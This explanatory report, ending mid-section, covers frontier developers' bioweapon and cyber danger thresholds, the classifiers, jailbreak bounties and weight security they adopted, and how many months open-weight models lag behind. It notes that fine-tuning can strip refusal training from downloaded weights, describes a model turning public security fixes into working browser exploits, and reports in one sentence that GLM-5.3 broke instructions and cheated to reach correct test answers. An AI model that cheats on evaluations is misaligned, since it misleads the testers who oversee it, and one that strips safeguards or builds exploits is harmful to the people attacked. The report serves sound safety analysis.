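# Open-weight AI models and the danger thresholds flagged by closed developers, 2025–2026

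## What did closed developers flag, and what did they change?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, many billions of them in a large model, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with enough computing power can run the downloaded model without asking its developer, or train it further on new data (fine-tuning). Most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 come from Chinese developers, in families such as DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on computers that its developer controls, and people can use it only by sending text to a service and getting text back.

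The difference became more important in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put extra safeguards around new closed models because they could not rule out that the models would help amateurs make mass-casualty weapons. Open-weight models of similar general ability followed within months, usually with weaker safeguards. How worrying this is depends first on what the closed developers had found.

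All three companies use written policies based on capability thresholds. Each threshold is a level of dangerous ability, which the developer defines in advance, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. The thresholds are meant to capture uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model that recites a textbook gives hardly any uplift, because people can already read the textbook. Anthropic has therefore tested people as well as models, comparing a group that had Claude with a group that had only the internet.

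Biology came first mainly because its worst case is so bad. A pathogen that spreads can kill people far from where it was released. Anthropic puts pandemics at the top of its list of risks and runs its own weapons tests only for biology. For chemical risk, it relies on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. For nuclear risk, it relies on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose results it does not publish. OpenAI also ranks biological threats as more severe than chemical ones. Its June 2025 post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warned that the company's coming models would reach the level of concern. The post added that the need for laboratory access and materials was still a barrier for amateurs, though not an absolute one.

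### The two thresholds

Anthropic's policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, every Claude model ran under ASL-2, which Anthropic describes as a baseline. It includes training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3, the next level, requires stronger protections of both kinds. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model triggers ASL-3 if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

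OpenAI's counterpart is the High capability level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

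The two thresholds are worded so similarly that a model meeting one would probably come near the other. Anthropic's is wider because it also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and it includes obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as producing one. OpenAI measures what a model adds to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic uses those of 2023, a slightly harder baseline to beat. The more important difference in practice is how the companies handle unclear test results. Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard even for a model that the company has not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. OpenAI's framework applies its requirement to models that cross the threshold, though in 2025 the company chose to act before it had proof that a model had done so.

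Each policy has a level above this one. Anthropic's ASL-4 covers substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. OpenAI's Critical level covers helping an expert devise a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the whole engineering job without a human. Neither company placed its 2025 models at these levels.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic launched under ASL-3 protections. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company's chief scientist explained the decision by saying the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic. Formally, however, Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the protections, and it reserved the right to drop them if further testing showed the model did not need them.

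The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 novices, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic reported uplift as the ratio of each group's average to the control group's, which was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

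Other tests gave questions and tasks directly to the model. Several came from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. Its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems and compares the model's answers with those of human experts.

| Test | Line that Anthropic had set | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× |
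| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules the danger out; over 80% rules it in | 83% (best of five attempts) |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% (five attempts) |
| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade order screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | Viable or evasive, never both |
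| LAB-Bench, general laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Three of four |

The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was mixed. On one virology task, it exceeded the threshold for ruling the danger in. It also beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but that result carried little information because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had done the same and Anthropic had released that model under ASL-2. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessors on the weapons questions. After three days of probing the model, Deloitte's biosecurity staff saw substantially increased risk in some of the steps toward a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

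The novice trial's ratio of 2.53 was within Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule the threshold out. The arithmetic supports some caution. With a control average of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's average, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points on each of those averages. Even flawless plans would have scored only 4 times the control average, so the trial could not have produced a fivefold ratio.

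The tests were only part of the reason for the stronger protections. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to apply them to its next top model whether or not it had established that they were needed, partly to be ready and partly to get practice. The results for Opus 4 gave it no reason to reverse that decision. Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2.

Human uplift trials were rare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one, listing "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Outside analysts Ho and Berg (2025) soon questioned the wider body of evidence as well, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

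### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, summer 2025

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites and run code. It was the first release OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. It argued that earlier models had been on the cusp of High, and that although each step since then looked minor, enough of them could take a model over the threshold.

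The scores fit that description. The agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median of 19 PhD scientists. It also answered questions about tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and seldom write down, and scored above the 80th-percentile expert score of 63% but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. Eight SecureBio staff found it roughly as capable as o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, except on tasks that reward searching many sources. On ten such questions, of a kind o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

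OpenAI also brought in seven biosecurity experts for three to five hours each. They thought the agent would most help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. But they worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

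OpenAI then ran a trial with novices, who were contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions, one with search engines only and one with ChatGPT agent as well. The questions were about either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect.

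The study had the statistical power to detect a large effect but could have missed a modest one. Its participants had an hour, compared with two days in Anthropic's study. They also used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI reported the result as a test of its safeguards. Anthropic's participants used a model with the safeguards removed, which is much closer to the situation of someone who downloads a model's weights and strips out the refusals.

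OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High, again stating that it had no definitive evidence. Test scores played little part in the decision, and on their own they do not show which models had extra safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports SecureBio results on the VCT of 41.4% for gpt-5-thinking, 22.6% for human experts and 42.0% for o3, which OpenAI had never classed as High. On a text-only version of the test, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.0% and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 45.8%.

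### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an "alert threshold" below each one to give early warning. In August 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN. The CBRN level itself covered significant help to a "low-resourced actor" that substantially raised the actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Google needed more study to determine whether the model had reached that level, but like Anthropic and OpenAI, it added protections before it had an answer.

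Of the three developers, only Google later determined whether its model had reached the level. In November 2025, it stated in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below it. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even trigger the CBRN alert, although Google had since revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm than to ability in isolation. Google kept the protections running anyway. A developer can therefore raise a flag as a precaution and later conclude that it was premature.

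xAI took a plainer line for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) sets out a basic refusal policy for requests that show clear intent to cause serious harm, with added emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. The company put the policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places ahead of each conversation, and found that this greatly reduced harmful answers.

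### What the developers switched on

The flagged models have several safeguards against dangerous requests. The first is the model's own training, which is a model-level safeguard because its effects are stored in the weights. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 to refuse all help with weaponisation, and to give no detailed, actionable help on biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. It then tested them on difficult prompts from people with PhDs relevant to biosafety. ChatGPT agent responded safely 88% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 92%, so training alone would have let the remaining unsafe responses through.

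The remaining misuse protections are system-level safeguards, which run alongside a hosted model. The most important are classifiers, separate AI models that monitor the conversation as it happens. Anthropic defined in writing which uses are prohibited, borderline or clearly fine, generated artificial examples of each, and trained its classifiers on them. The classifiers check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of content, which at first covered only biological weapons. OpenAI's version has two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer. In tests on deliberately hard examples, the second stage caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted those false alarms so that the system would miss less.

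Slower review backs up the classifiers. Anthropic runs more thorough monitors over past conversations, pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks (prompting tricks that reliably defeat the whole system), and has contractors watch public forums and black markets for new ones. When it finds one, it aims to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks, and a fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once. OpenAI has a similar repair process. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.

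Account controls matter because both companies expect an attacker to need repeated help over a long period, which OpenAI puts at weeks or months, so there is time to notice. OpenAI bans users who seek help with a biological threat, tries to stop them returning under other names, and may inform the police in extreme cases. With GPT-5, it had to extend these controls to software that other companies built on the model. OpenAI gave those companies a way to label each end user, so that it could block one person without cutting off the whole business, and it reserved the right to demand identity or payment details. Legitimate scientists need a way around the filters, so Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some of them, and OpenAI was building a similar programme.

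The last measure protects the weights from theft, since someone running a stolen copy would avoid all the other safeguards. Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls. Employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and company devices run only approved software. The least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are large, this limit gives staff time to spot a theft. The ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but it does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically.

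Only the refusal training stays with a model after it is downloaded, and further training can undo it. Classifiers, monitoring and bans work only when the developer runs the service. An open-weight developer can use them on its own website, but anyone can avoid them by running the model elsewhere, and later patches will not reach that copy. Security against theft has no purpose once the weights are public. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard says in a footnote that fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove, so the required attack tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if a developer releases the weights. If so, a model at the flagged level could hardly meet ASL-3 and be open-weight.

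### Cyber ability, and the position in 2026

The first flags for hacking ability also came in 2025, from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of its models to reach the alert threshold for help with high-impact cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded with mitigations and more frequent testing. In August, Deep Think solved 4 of 12 hard challenges on the company's main cyber benchmark. By November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, but Google DeepMind still placed it below the full threshold. To reach OpenAI's High level for hacking ability, a model must remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 below that level.

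Anthropic has continued to flag biological risk. Its current scheme separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2, and applies the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8.

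## How many months behind are open-weight models?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to keep the flagged level of ability out of reach. How long those safeguards could work depends partly on how soon people could download a model about as good. The usual measure is the lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Testers have measured it mostly for general ability. Among the dangerous abilities, hacking is the best measured.

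### How to compute a lag

To estimate how far an open model lags, a tester runs it and closed models on the same tests, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and subtracts that model's release date from the open model's.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Progress Index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's common scale for models from different years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Its weights became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level.

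By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Kimi's score and the date a closed model first matched it are both fixed, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, when it drops. An estimate made on launch day will usually be shorter than one made two months later, and some of the disagreement between published figures comes only from this difference in timing.

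The 64-day lag is the age of the closed model that Kimi matched. It does not measure how long open-weight developers will need to match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index on 3 December with 368. That will be known only once one of them has matched it.

### The 400-point scale

Matching scores is easy with one test but harder with a dozen, because a model may be ahead on some and behind on others, and testers seldom have results for every model on every test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, handles this with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams.

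CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out the formula. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of solving the task. That chance rises towards 100% the further ability exceeds difficulty, and falls towards zero the further it drops below. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Because the estimates account for how hard each task was, CAISI can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

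CAISI plots the results on a scale where a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400), the same spacing that chess ratings use.

Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its odds of success are 1. A model 200 points stronger has odds of √10, or about 3.16, and solves the task 76% of the time (3.16/4.16). A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 and solves it 91% of the time (10/11). On a much harder task, the same 400 points raise the success rate only from 1% to about 9%, and on an easier one from 91% to 99%. Two models can therefore differ greatly in ability but score almost the same on a test that is easy for both.

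For general ability, CAISI fitted the scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and it fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks. The approach is deliberately simple. Because it sums up everything a model can do in one number, strength in mathematics can offset weakness in software.

### General ability

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, puts open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has published more precise estimates that are consistent with this, collected in its *Open-weight models*. In October 2025 it found an average lag of about three months on its Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The gap was around 7 points, which Epoch AI compared to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points.

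CAISI's results are less favorable to the open models. In late 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its performance relative to Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic flagged and by then more than five months old, varied widely by subject. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (83.8% against 78.8%), and on competition mathematics (93.1% against 82.2% on one test). It scored lower on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix (56.2% against 66.7%), and on both cyber benchmarks.

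CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the closed frontier. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and placed it level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. The scores below, all percentages, show how uneven the gap was. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

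| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
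| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score above 90% on the mathematics and science tests, and the differences are mostly within the margin of error. The tests that still separate them require a model to work through a long task with tools, and GLM-5.2 was behind on every one.

Raschka's figures are the most recent. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 175 days. Including Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 64 days, the lags range from roughly two to six months. They show no obvious steady trend, since Llama 3.1, from 2024, had a shorter lag than most of the later models.

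Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, measured the lag differently, using data from METR, a research group that rates models by the length of task they can finish half the time, measured in hours of human work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months. It estimates that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When the best open-weight model can manage a seven-hour task, the best closed one can manage a task of about twelve hours. Mozilla also found that the task length for open-weight models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up, but two fitted trends are weak evidence for that forecast.

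### Hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and uses two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and finding flaws in software. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

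The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release.

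AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI gives the range results less weight than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also notes that a model may stall on a range either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing over a long task.

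The open models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), not the same budget in dollars. Someone with $85 could run V4 Pro on the range about 70 times. The extra runs would help only if the model failed in different places on different runs. In that case, a comparison at equal cost would give a shorter lag than AISI's.

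AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3 within days of its launch on 16 July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

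The other test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches: crashing the program, reading and writing its memory, taking over its flow, and finally running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it reached the final stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20. Because of the partial credit, Kimi K3's score understates how far it trails those models at the final stage, which gives an attacker control of the target.

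The joint assessment does not convert any of this into months. Its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026 and did considerably better. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so GLM-5.3 had no lag on that test, but it was behind both models on ExploitBench.

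Anthropic's researchers examined GLM-5.3 in September and found that it could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced five months earlier with Mythos Preview (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic had some interest in this finding, because it competes with Z.ai and had kept Mythos Preview from general release. Other testers have since reported similar findings. Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that the model worked back from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A user had only to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords.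 The model started from a patch, as in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 had failed at the last stage of that job in July.

GLM-5.3 did less well on whole operations. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed 3 of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but still short of the leading closed ones. In separate tests the model broke its instructions, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that some of its correct answers came from cheating, behaviour that leads testers to overrate a model if they miss it.

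Epoch AI estimated the lag from GLM-5.3's results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leading models in October scored 171.

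Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months looks longer than AISI's four to seven mostly because Epoch AI counted back from October, when it published. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August, the same scores give four to five months, close to AISI's result for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the cyber gap widened again over the summer. They also predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

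A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability between two models, because progress at the frontier is uneven. The best closed score on this index rose by 8 points between March and April 2026, then by only 6 more up to October. Open-weight models scoring 158 and 165 would both match a closed model from April, so they would have almost the same lag despite a large difference in ability. In a related warning in July, AISI said its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

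### Why the estimates differ

The disagreements are easiest to see where several testers have measured the same model.

| Measurement | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | At least 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability | About 8 months | About 6 months |

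The first row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open-weight models. The page matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, while CAISI matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2. The longest estimate of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than three times the shortest.

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. Kimi K2 Thinking was ahead of Opus 4 in mathematics and behind it in software, so their average scores depend on how many tests of each kind are included. Tests of less common skills can give longer lags. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, compared with four months on its general index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that judging all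 models by one fixed set is a mistake. The paper says that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although the model had come within months of the closed frontier on benchmarks, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune.

Contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data and the model partly recalls what it should be working out, is harder to establish. Public benchmarks are the most exposed. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished benchmark. The table of GLM-5.2's scores shows the same pattern. GPT-5.5 was 6 percentage points ahead of it on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 36 points ahead on PortBench. Converted roughly into odds, GPT-5.5's lead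 was a factor of about 1.4 on the public test and 5 on the private one, so a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the difference.

Contamination would produce that pattern. Open-weight models may simply be worse at long tasks, which would have the same effect because rewriting a whole program takes longer than fixing one bug. A developer can also tune a model towards the style of well-known benchmarks without training on the answers. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected this of Kimi K3, whose benchmark scores were very strong but whose performance seemed brittle to him. He offered this as an impression.

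He also connected the longer lag AISI measured on the simulated network with the common industry view that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. The evidence on long tasks is mixed, however. The lag AISI measured for GLM-5.2 grew from four months on short tasks to almost seven on the network, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both fell well short of the closed leaders on multi-stage attacks. But Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, which also comes from a measure of task length, is no longer than the general estimates. Open-weight models may be particularly weak at long network attacks, or AISI may have too few ranges for a reliable number.

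A model's score also depends on the instructions, tools and computing budget that the tester gives it. AISI did no special work to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. Even one tester's results can differ. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while its joint assessment with AISI gives 24%. Attackers who have a copy of the weights can spend months on prompts, tools and further training, which no tester has done.

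The last source of disagreement is which version of a closed model to compare with. CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests to measure the most the models could do. The public uses those models with the safeguards on, and they may refuse hacking tasks. For these users, the practical gap between closed and open-weight models is smaller than the tests suggest, and the open model may be more useful for some tasks.

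Counting unreleased models would instead lengthen the estimated lag. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mythos Preview raises the same problem because its release was restricted. A comparison of downloadable models with those on sale should exclude such models, but an estimate of how long an ability exists before anyone can download it has to include them. This adds the time the developer kept the model private to the lag.

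## Have open-weight models reached the flagged level in biology?

Closed developers first flagged models for biology, but testers have mostly measured how far open-weight models lag in general ability and hacking. The biology results come mainly from written tests. On those tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 scored at least as high as GPT-5, which OpenAI flagged in August 2025, and close to GPT-5.5, a flagged model from April 2026. There is much less evidence on whether these open-weight models would help a novice enough to meet the thresholds.

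Written tests dominate because outsiders can easily compare their results across developers and over time. They made up about 40% of the published biological evaluations that Ho and Berg reviewed from Anthropic, 50% of those from OpenAI and 80% of those from Google DeepMind.

### What SecureBio's tests measure

The best-known tests come from SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and test-takers must work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks dangerous AI abilities, the VCT tests knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. The questions cover techniques with both medical and harmful uses, such as isolating and genetically altering viruses. SecureBio left out openly hazardous material.

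The scoring is strict. In the usual format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to pick every true one and no false ones. If Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question *i* and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model picks, then

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ],

where N is the number of questions and the bracket counts 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Four statements allow 15 possible answers and ten allow 1,023, so random guessing earns almost nothing. A model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get 66% of the four-statement questions right (0.9⁴) but only 35% of the ten-statement ones (0.9¹⁰). A score of 50% therefore means the model is right about individual statements much more than half the time.

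*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when compared with each on the same questions.

SecureBio has since built three companion tests, all text-only.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Routine laboratory methods and what to do when they fail | 200 | About 33% |
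| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work on the pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts | 100 | About 31% |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | Rare specialist knowledge, with free-form answers | 96 | About 14% |

These tests are useful because easier ones no longer distinguish between the models. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) and gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) both scored about 86% on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On the text-only part of the VCT, Llama 4 Maverick scored 27% and gpt-oss-120b scored 41%.

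GPT-5.5 is the best-documented closed model for comparison. SecureBio tested it in April 2026, before its release, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. It scored 52.0% on the full VCT, refused no questions, and did better than every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. In 2025, gpt-5-thinking had scored 41.4%. OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry, according to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how models refuse biological requests. GPT-5.5 is therefore a flagged model, and it is considerably stronger than the flagged models of 2025.

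### How the open-weight models scored

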